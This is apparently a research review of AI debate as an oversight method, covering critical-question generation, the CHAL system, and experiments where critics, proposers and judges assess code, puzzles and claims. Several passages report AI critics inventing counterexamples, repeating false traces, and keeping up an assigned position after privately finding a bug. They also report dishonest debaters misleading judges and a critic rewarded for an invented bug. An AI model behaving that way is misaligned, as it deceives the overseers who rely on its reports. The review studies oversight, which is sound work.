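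In a one-off critique, this lets the critic win against every answer if the judge follows the shifting-burden theory, because every question goes unanswered. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so its wins carry no information about whether an answer is correct.

When the proposer gets a turn to reply, the question can be informative because proposers with right and wrong answers may differ in how well they reply. Suppose, for illustration, that proposers fail to reply satisfactorily 60% of the time when their answer is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. A judge who rejects an answer whenever the reply fails then has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is very good for a single question.

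Now let the critic ask ten such questions, and let the judge reject the answer if any reply fails. If the replies succeed or fail independently, the rates become

hit rate = 1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 99.99%, false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The critic now catches nearly every wrong answer but also defeats about two thirds of the right ones. In practice it would probably defeat fewer right answers, because the replies wouldn't be independent and a well-informed proposer tends to answer all the questions well. But if the judge rejects an answer whenever any question goes unanswered, there still needs to be a limit on how many questions the critic can ask.

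A more selective remedy, based on the Carneades distinction, is to let the critic challenge assumptions freely but require it to bring evidence for exceptions. This would block most unsupported "unless" clauses, but it would also block some correct objections. For example, a critic may correctly suspect that the coding model generated its tests from the patch but be unable to prove it because only the proposer has the logs. Gordon and colleagues note that civil procedure may place the burden of proof on whichever party has better access to the evidence. In AI debate, that would mean requiring the proposer to show where the tests came from, even if the critic has no evidence for its suspicion.

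### How well models write critical questions

Researchers have mostly tested whether models can produce critical questions at all. In a 2024 study, Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave two models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, 21 passages from US election debates and the BBC programme *Moral Maze*, and asked for the critical questions that each passage raised. Of the 495 questions the models produced, about 62% were relevant to the passage. Only 28% were both relevant and valid, meaning that the annotators could connect the question to a labelled argument and that an answer could make the argument less acceptable. The true share may be higher, because some relevant questions concerned arguments that nobody had labelled.

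The irrelevant questions failed in a few distinct ways:

- 13% were so general that they would fit any argument, such as a question about what assumptions the argument makes.
- 10% introduced a concept that wasn't in the passage.
- 9% misread the speaker and criticised a claim the speaker hadn't made.
- 5% had other problems, and often weren't questions.

Including a definition of critical questions in the prompt lowered the share of relevant questions from 81% to 71% for Llama 2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr. With the definition, a third of Zephyr's output was generic. Both models are very old by current standards, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a critic could do today.

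The comparison with Walton's lists may be less out of date. Calvo Figueras and Agerri also filled in the theoretical templates by hand for the same passages and classified both sets of valid questions by subject.

| What the question asks about | Questions from the theory | Valid questions from models |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| Relation between premises and conclusion | 27% | 21% |
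| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| The source | 11% | 3% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| Definitions | 0% | 16% |

The models rarely generated questions about exceptions or sources, which are the questions most likely to lead to undercutting attacks. If this is also true of newer models, a checklist could help by prompting them for these questions. The models did generate questions about definitions, which the theoretical lists left out entirely and both annotators considered valid.

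*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) scaled this up to 220 passages and 4,976 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it couldn't. They rated 61% useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

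For the benchmark, 11 models each wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. The scorers matched every new question to a labelled one that asked for the same information, and gave it the same label. The table shows two percentages of useful questions for some of the models. The first uses matching by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed best with people, and the second is an average over three matching methods.

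| Model | Useful, matched by Claude | Useful, average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.3% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 36.2% | 41.8% |

These scores are somewhat too low, because a question with no match counted as not useful. Still, 43% of the original reference questions for the test passages were useful, so the best models weren't much better than picking from that list at random. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

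The way the models got their scores is a more lasting worry. Half of the questions from the two Qwen2.5-VL models followed one of two templates, which asked how the speaker addresses some related matter or what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best average, mainly repeated the template "What evidence supports the claim that…?" It did better than Qwen because it chose better claims to ask about. A critic can therefore do well on this benchmark by finding weak claims and raising a sufficiency objection to them. That might be a reasonable way to start a debate, but a critic can also ask for evidence for a true claim that the speaker didn't bother to support.

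A question can also count as "useful" without exposing a wrong answer. The passages are political arguments with no labels for whether their conclusions are true, so the benchmark can't measure a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri's least encouraging result is that models were poor judges of critical questions. When they asked models to label questions directly, without labelled questions to compare them with, no model's agreement with people exceeded a kappa of 0.1. They tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B and Prometheus 2, a model specialised in evaluation, and found that examples, different prompts and fine-tuning barely helped. A judge this unreliable could easily count a pointless question against a good answer.

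A 2025 shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same problem, also used the benchmark's passages. The organisers graded 13 submissions by hand. The winning team, from the research institute ELLIS Alicante, used two small open models, one to write many candidate questions and another to choose the most relevant. This is best-of-N sampling, selecting for relevance instead of persuasiveness. Its success is a little surprising because models labelled single questions poorly, though picking the best of a group may be easier than grading one question alone.

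Critical questions can also help a model check its own work. In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) had models test their reasoning against such questions before answering. On a set of reasoning and mathematics problems, the models did better than with a plain prompt or an instruction to think step by step. This is some evidence that the questions help find real errors, although a model checking itself, unlike a debater, isn't trying to beat an opponent or persuade a judge.

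### A debate system with a menu of attacks

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a debate system with a built-in checklist. Every challenger must declare one of the three ASPIC+ attack types and one of 27 fixed strategies.

| Attack | Number | Strategies on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | 10 | Poor evidence; unfounded assumption; strong claim on weak support; no testable predictions; too much confidence; a question the opponent admits is open; definition too broad; definition too narrow; unethical consequences; harm to particular groups |
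| Rebutting | 6 | Contrary evidence; counterexample; an objection the opponent has recorded but not fully answered; a better explanation of the opponent's evidence; ethical counterargument; a stronger competing duty |
| Undercutting | 11 | A step that doesn't follow; circular reasoning; inconsistency; a term that changes meaning; overgeneralisation; circular definition; definition that presupposes the conclusion; definition that merges two concepts; values drawn from facts alone; conflicting values; irrelevant ethical principle |

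Unlike Walton's questions, these strategies don't depend on the scheme, so a challenger has the same options whether the opponent cites an expert or a cause. The classification of some strategies is doubtful. Objecting that a position has terrible consequences isn't really undermining, because its premises could all still be true. Several others, such as pressing the opponent on an open question, are sufficiency objections.

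Each agent in CHAL argues from an assigned worldview and writes out its position as definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, each with a strength between 0 and 1. No claim may be stronger than its weakest support. Agents then challenge one another's positions, and the defender may refute, concede or defer. A separate model, the adjudicator, scores the challenge and the reply from 0 to 1. It upholds whichever side leads by at least 0.15 and otherwise leaves the exchange unresolved. After each round, the agents revise their positions.

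In the main experiments, an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debated whether free will exists. The agents and the adjudicator were all copies of o4-mini. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates of five rounds in each condition. They varied whether the adjudicator scored logic, Kantian ethics or both, and in one condition added a Phenomenologist, who treats first-person experience as a source of knowledge. The attack columns below show the average number of attacks per debate, summed across all agents.

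| Condition | Undermining | Rebutting | Undercutting | Challenge upheld | Reply upheld | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 32.1 | 1.5 | 16.2 | 58.6% | 33.5% | 7.8% |
| Logic and ethics | 28.7 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 63.7% | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| Ethics | 30.6 | 2.1 | 16.2 | 13.5% | 13.3% | 73.2% |
| Logic and ethics, three agents | 90.3 | 3.5 | 53.6 | 68.0% | 19.7% | 12.3% |

In the two-agent debates, about 62% of attacks were undermining, 34% undercutting and 4% rebutting. The pattern was much the same in single debates on genetic modification and on rights for AI. Rebutting strategies make up 22% of those available, so their number doesn't explain why agents hardly used them. The scoring might explain it, because a claim can't be stronger than its weakest support, so a successful attack on one definition can weaken everything that depends on it. Counterexamples to a theory of free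 will may also be hard to find.

The labels may also be unreliable. In CHAL, agents keep a list of objections to their own position, with a type and strategy for each. In the one complete final position that Giovannelli and Kent publish, 11 of the 21 objections have a strategy that isn't among the options agents are given, such as "hasty_generalization". The agent labelled that objection undermining, but it attacks the step from a few cases to a general claim, which makes it undercutting. If challengers made the same mistake, the true share of undercutting attacks is higher than 34%.

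Giovannelli and Kent don't report which types of attack or strategy succeeded. They break down the verdicts only by agent and by adjudicator, and they publish only selected excerpts. The excerpts show that a challenge may be upheld for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the objection. In one debate scored on both logic and ethics, the Supernaturalist objected that brain signals which predict a decision might not cause it. The Empiricist cited experiments in which stimulating the brain changed people's decisions. The adjudicator wrote that this resolved the objection, but upheld the challenge on the grounds that denying free will undermines human autonomy.

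Among the ethics debates alone, two contained nearly the same exchange about whether moral responsibility requires free will. The adjudicator upheld the reply in one and the challenge in the other, reversing the scores of 0.3 and 0.8.

Another excerpt shows how the burden of proof can affect a ruling. The Phenomenologist cited experiments in which people reported feeling that they caused their own actions. The Empiricist asked whether people might have made up that story afterwards. The adjudicator noted that there was no direct evidence for this, but called it a legitimate point and upheld the challenge, partly because the Phenomenologist's reply also lacked evidence. Under the backup-evidence theory, the challenge should have failed for lack of evidence before the reply was considered.

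CHAL's performance score does penalize bad challenges. A challenger gains one point when its challenge is upheld, loses half a point when the reply wins, and gets zero when the exchange is unresolved. Under the logic adjudicator's verdicts, an average challenge earns 0.586 − 0.5 × 0.335 ≈ 0.42 points, so an agent trained on this score would have good reason to keep challenging.

We can't tell from the experiments whether the menu helped, because Giovannelli and Kent varied the adjudicator, the agents and the topic but never ran the system without the menu. They also didn't test judge accuracy, because they chose questions with no agreed answer. They argue that debate is most valuable on such questions, since on questions with known answers it often does no better than a majority vote among models. By "truth" they mean the most defensible position. To test whether a menu makes verdicts more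 accurate, researchers would need to run the same critics with and without it on questions with known answers.

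## Attacking the conclusion: counterexamples and rival answers

A critic can attack a conclusion by arguing for a rival answer, one that can't be right if the proposer's is. If the proposer says that the network code caused a crash, "the database caused it" is a rival answer. A critic can also give a counterexample, a case in which the proposer's answer fails, such as a list that a program leaves out of order when the proposer has said that it sorts every list.

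Counterexamples and rival answers are both rebutting attacks, but the judge has to evaluate them differently. A rival answer comes with its own argument, so the judge has to weigh two cases and may prefer the one that merely sounds better. A counterexample lets the judge set most of both cases aside and look at one input. The judge needs to know whether the input is allowed, what the program does with it, and what the program should do with it. If the input is allowed and the program handles it incorrectly, the program is wrong, however good the argument for it was.

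Counterexamples only work against general claims, though. A claim about a single event, such as "the network code caused the crash," has none, so a critic who doubts it must argue for another cause or attack the argument. Failing to find a counterexample to a general claim is weak evidence that the claim is true, unless the search would probably have found any that existed.

### Why assigned sides produce rival answers

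When experimenters assign each debater an answer, a debater wins only if the judge picks that answer. Debaters can win by refuting the opponent, but they can also win by building a good case of their own, which they can always attempt. Some experimenters require this. Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning. In a debate about American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, one debater argued that the government restricted an existing market, and the other argued that it only supported exploratory research.

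Debaters who defend rival answers may not attack each other's answers. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that they first tried debates between two proposers with separate solutions. They abandoned this format because the judge scored each debater only on its own answer, which gave debaters no incentive to engage with each other. In a related test on programming problems, they gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one. Macro-F1 barely changed with the larger models (0.695 to 0.717, a difference that could be due to chance) and fell with the smaller ones (0.694 to 0.638).

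*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success for assigned sides. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who couldn't see the story chose between the answers. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

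The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if its exact words appeared in the text. The judge could therefore know that a verified quotation was real without trusting the debater who used it. A debater with the wrong answer could still choose misleading passages, but its opponent could respond by quoting the line that came next.

Verified quotations help much less when the judge already has the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended assigned-side debate to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all their tasks when they assigned the consultant's side at random. Compared with letting judges answer on their own, debate helped on tasks with a hidden text but gave mixed results on the others. When the judge can see everything, debaters can add only reasoning, which a weak judge may be unable to assess.

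### People weighing two cases

Rival answers may be most useful on disputed factual questions, where there is often no single case to check. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for one side, which was the correct side half the time.

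Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 sessions. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after.

The judges gave an answer before the discussion, so the table can show hit and false-alarm rates for attacks on that first answer, calculated from Rahman and colleagues' figures. The consultancy rows cover only sessions where the consultant argued against the judge's first answer.

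| Judges and format | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, opposing consultant | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Mainstream, debate | 43% | 13% | 30 points |
| Sceptical, opposing consultant | 72% | 39% | 33 points |
| Sceptical, debate | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

A lone consultant arguing for a rival answer persuaded most mainstream judges who had started with the right answer to abandon it. These judges changed their minds less often when they heard both cases, especially if they had started out right. Sceptical judges also changed their minds less often in debates, but the effect was no stronger for those who had started out right. This fits the accuracy results, where debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptical ones. Some of these percentages come from small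 groups, and the 78% figure is based on only 40 sessions.

The newer experiments by Carro and colleagues gave judges a harder task. They chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no significant effect. The improvement from debate is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

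Among model judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant. When several similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

In work on training critics, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues similarly found that getting a judge to adopt the true solution seemed considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes.

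### A critic that doesn't need a rival answer

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer or disagree without offering another solution. They tested five pairings, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. They tested three of the pairings on 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the other two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

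For the programming problems, the judge's instructions required "a concrete failing input with a traced wrong output" to reject a solution, so a critic who wanted a rejection had good reason to look for a counterexample. In the grid puzzles, one definite mismatch between the proposed grid and the rule was enough for rejection.

The table compares debate with open consultancy. "Wrongly accepted" is the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong answer.

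| Debaters and judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Wrongly accepted, consultancy | Wrongly accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 0.69 | 0.83 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Grids | 0.77 | 0.91 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Grids | 0.62 | 0.77 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B and 20B | Code | 0.78 | 0.79 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
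| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.74 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairings and had no measurable effect on the last two. Where it helped, judges rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. With the larger Qwen models, for example, the judge rejected about 39% of wrong answers under consultancy and 67% under debate. It rejected about 5% of right answers under both.

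Almost all of this came from the critic's opening. On the three pairings that improved, adding reply turns left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged. Reply turns changed more of the verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3 4B. It accepted 104 answers it would otherwise have rejected and rejected 28 it would otherwise have accepted, but its macro-F1 didn't improve. These results cover only verdicts on finished answers, so replies could still matter in training.

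### Two counterexamples in practice

A counterexample decided one case from the larger Qwen pairing. The problem gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n points whose sizes add up to s. A point's size counts the point itself and everything below it. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No".

The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when every other point is attached directly to the top one. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n. The judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, for which no tree works because the smallest total is 5. The program printed "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5. The judge rejected the program, although it had accepted it when it saw no debate.

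In their summary of this case, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with finding the faulty limit. But in the full transcript, the critic agreed with the proposer and reported no bugs. However, some of its private reasoning leaked into its speech. In that reasoning, it worked out the correct minimum, noticed that n = 2 and s = 2 would break the program, and then decided to keep defending its original position, as instructed. The proposer dismissed that input as a hypothetical edge case. The judge built the decisive counterexample itself, but with a very strong hint.

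The grid puzzle they showcase is similar. The critic noticed that the proposed grid contained two copies of the input pattern, decided that this proved nothing, and agreed with the proposer. The judge went back to the examples, found only one copy in each, and rejected the grid. In both cases the critic reached the wrong verdict but gave the judge something to check.

In the GPT-OSS pairing, a counterexample failed. The problem was to find how many grid points someone must block to separate all points within distance n of the centre from the points outside. The program rounded n up to a power of two and multiplied the result by four. This gives the correct sample answers of 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3, but for n = 4 it gives 16 when the correct answer is 20.

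The critic correctly said that the program was wrong, but its counterexamples were for a different program, one that prints 4 × n. It claimed that the program would print 12 for n = 3 and 0 for n = 0, when the real program prints 16 and 1, both correct. The judge looked at the real code, dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a judge ignoring a valid counterexample at n = 0, and say that the program has no special case for zero. The code in the full transcript does have one, so the judge was right about that input. The judge's mistake was in its test of n = 10, where the program prints 64 but the correct answer is 56. It took its expected answer, 64, from the proposer's own formula, so the test couldn't have exposed the error.

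Even the official answer can be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues corrected BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, they found at least one flaw in 646 of them. One task asks for a series of dates including both the start and the end, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but its test checks for nine. A critic could truthfully say that a sensible program fails this test. Counterexamples need an agreed standard for the right output, so they suit programming better than many other subjects.

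### Checking a claim and trusting testimony

A critic can also invent a counterexample. In another programming debate, the critic traced a correct program but skipped the line that reduces a counter, so it reported an output of −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the same trace.

Some invented figures show what checking is worth. Suppose a critic presents a counterexample to every answer. It finds a real one for 70% of wrong answers and makes up the rest. A judge who trusts the critic will reject everything, so the attack has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. A judge who checks each counterexample and gets the check right 90% of the time has

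hit rate = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, false-alarm rate = 10%.

The critic's speeches are the same in both cases. The attack becomes informative only because the judge does some work.

Elasky and colleagues use this difference to explain why debate helped some pairings and not others. They had Claude Opus read a sample of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule. The table shows how often the judge had done so and how often the critic objected to wrong and right answers, calculated from their counts.

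| Debaters and judge | Critic objected to wrong answers | Critic objected to right answers | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | 73% | 5% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 78% | 1% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 49% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B and 20B | 47% | 4% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | 63% | 16% | 67% | 53% |

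The judges that benefited from debate nearly always checked, while the other two checked less once a critic was present. The GPT-OSS judge's rate of checking fell to 16% when it saw only the critic's opening, possibly because the critic gave it little to check. In the published GPT-OSS transcript, the critic's opening contains only the decision "DISAGREE," whereas the Qwen and Opus critics work through several tests in their openings. If most GPT-OSS openings were like this, the judge usually had the critic's verdict but no reasoning to check.

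The high checking rates may also overstate how carefully the judges check. They cover only correct verdicts, and nobody compared Claude's labels with human ones. In their June 2026 update, Elasky and colleagues found that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify everything. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, so difficulty could explain some of the gap. Still, a judge can write out a long check and simply accept the critic's conclusion.

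Checking can even make the judge's verdicts worse if the judge checks the wrong claim. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, Marcellino (2026) ran debates about imaginary countries, with one honest and one dishonest debater. The judge couldn't see the description of the country but could ask another model whether the description supported a claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

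| Judge | No questions | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The smaller judge's new mistakes mostly came from confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting that debater's whole case. The larger judge more often asked about a sound statement by the honest debater and got a misleading "no." With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in a smaller sample of 39 debates. A real counterexample can't be irrelevant, because if it holds up, the answer is wrong.

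### The dispute over macro-F1

The June update added three pairings on competition mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in five of all eight pairings. GPT-OSS, which debate hadn't helped on code, scored 0.75 with debate in mathematics, up from 0.68 with consultancy. But its judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the proposer's answer, with no critic or consultant. Debate seems to have protected this judge from one-sided persuasion without helping it find more errors. The larger Qwen pairing did gain something from its critic in mathematics, scoring 0.69 with debate and 0.64 with the answer alone.

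A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly, because judges whose verdicts are more evenly split score higher on it. A judge who accepts half of all answers at random can outscore one who accepts 90% at random. Since consultancy makes judges accept more answers, debate might score better even if its judges are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and calculated how much it mattered. On code, the larger Qwen pairing's judge accepted about 86% of answers under consultancy and 79% under debate. Judges accepting answers at random at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.487 and 0.498, about one point apart, but the actual difference was 14 points. Plain accuracy was also higher under debate, by 7.6 points for this pairing and by about 11 points for both pairings on grid puzzles.

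They also scored the judge's verdicts with Youden's J, which here is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. On code, J rose by about 29 points for the larger Qwen pairing. The objection is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't account for the main gains.

The same commenter said that a critic who is free to agree sounds more like "a scaffolded grader" than a debater. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol isn't adversarial. The freedom to agree probably helps explain why the critics in the table above objected to so few right answers, since an assigned opponent would have had to object to all of them.

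### Is it the counterexample or the critic?

These experiments can't separate the effect of counterexamples from that of a capable critic, because Elasky and colleagues didn't compare different kinds of attack. Their best predictor of whether debate would help was how much better the critic was at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that improved and about as good as the judge in the other two. Because there were only five pairings, this is no more than a promising hypothesis.

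A further test supports the same conclusion. Elasky and colleagues reused the larger Qwen pairing's debates on code but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score with debate hardly changed, but the stronger judge caught more errors without a critic. The objections were the same, so their value depended on what the judge would otherwise have missed.

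They also gave the original judge a simpler prompt that no longer demanded a failing input. Macro-F1 with debate went from 0.83 to 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance. So the explicit demand for a counterexample doesn't seem to be what made debate work, although the critics had already written their speeches and the judge could still use any counterexamples in them. A cleaner test would keep the critic's verdict the same and vary what the judge sees with it: nothing, a case for another answer, or a failing input.

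The critics' false objections give some evidence that the form of an objection matters. Critics objected to a right answer in 0.8–1.7% of all grid puzzles and in 3.0–10.7% of programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the rate is lower for grid puzzles because a made-up rule rarely fits several example grids, while a false trace through a program can convince a judge who doesn't run the code. But different models did the two tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

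## Attacking a stated premise or step, and what happens when the flaw cannot be located

A critic with no counterexample to the whole answer can still claim that one step in the proposer's argument is false, which can save the judge a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the proposer traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The critic then challenges a line in the trace that calls a library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can then look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

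The judge still has to know whether the argument depends on the disputed step. If both versions of the library handle this input the same way, the critic has found a false statement but no reason to reject the change. Even if the argument fails, the answer may be right.

An argument that needs every one of its steps fails if any of them is false. But if the judge checks the step the critic attacked and finds nothing wrong, that alone is little evidence about the other steps. The judge can trust them only if the critic would have found any false step.

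### How many flaws critiques help people find

OpenAI ran two early studies of this ability. The older one, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), asked people to list every flaw they could find in a short summary of a longer text. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws.

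A longer list might only mean that people had accepted bad critiques. To check, the team had writers put a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw in their summaries. The same writers then judged whether other people had found the flaw and whether those people's other criticisms were valid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without help | With help |
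|---|---|---|
| People found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With the model's help, people wrote more critiques, but the share that were valid hardly changed, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. That matters if a judge treats any criticism as grounds for rejection. Most of the model's critiques pointed out something missing from the summary, so the 50% figure is only partly about false statements.

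In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques. CriticGPT quotes a passage of the code and comments on it, so each critique shows where the supposed flaw is. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

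CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this tradeoff. It sampled 28 critiques, scored each on its predicted quality plus a bonus for every passage the critique flagged, and chose the one with the highest score. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones.

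In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers who saw no critique. The comparison is a little unfair, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group. About three quarters of the critic's complaints didn't lead to a much lower rating, though some of those may have identified real but minor flaws.

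A critic that complains about everything it doubts will invent more flaws, so it needs a way to choose which doubts to raise. In *Argument Undermining*, Alshomary, Syed and colleagues (2021) built a system that rates the strength of an argument's premises and then writes a counterargument against the weak ones. Their evaluations supported targeting weak premises, and people judging correctness and richness of content preferred its counterarguments to those of a leading earlier system. But the evaluations measured the quality of the counterarguments and didn't test whether attacking the weakest premise helps a judge work out if the conclusion is true.

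The best premise to attack is the crux, the one that decides the disagreement. The weakest premise may hardly matter to the conclusion. Suppose a proposer says that a patch works because users have stopped complaining and because one of the tests reproduces the original crash. The claim about users is probably easier to dispute, but the argument could still hold without it. The critic would do better to check the test, even if it thinks the claim about the test is 85% likely to be true.

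### Knowing that an answer is wrong without knowing why

Saunders and colleagues noticed that a model could sometimes tell an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw to a person. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between their ability to recognise bad answers and their ability to explain the flaws did not clearly narrow.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides data for measuring both abilities. Its five datasets contain long solutions to difficult problems in subjects including medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts have either confirmed that each solution is correct or described its errors. Recchia and colleagues asked eight models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. A Claude model then judged whether the error they named was the one the expert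 had described.

The table shows the best score on each task. The first is an F1 score for correct solutions, and the second is the share of flawed solutions in which the model named the right error. These measures differ, so the gap between them means little by itself.

| Dataset | Correct or flawed? (F1) | Named the right error | Who else tried to name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 80.4% | One clinician: 34.4% |
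| Science | 0.80 | 69.1% | o3, shown a correct solution: 78.5% |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87.4% | o3, shown a correct solution: 90.5% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 76.8% | Human experts: 59.6% |
| Right verdict on a program, wrong reasons | Not scored | 40.1% | Human experts: 26.4% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 86.6% | One expert: 86.7% |

On the same science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but it was worse at naming the error. Some apparent misses may be disagreements about where an argument first goes wrong, since o3 often picked a different first error from the expert even when it had a correct solution to compare. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

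The arguments in the fifth row are the most worrying for AI debate. Their conclusions about whether a program works are correct but their reasoning is faulty, and the best model identified the flaw only 40.1% of the time. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is also wrong. If a critic invents a bug in a program that has a different, real bug, a judge who believes the critic will correctly conclude that the program doesn't work. The judge's verdict would be scored as accurate, and a critic rewarded based on the verdict would get full reward for inventing the bug.

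### When people look for flaws and find none

Human judges could try to find the flaw themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Then they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and estimated again.

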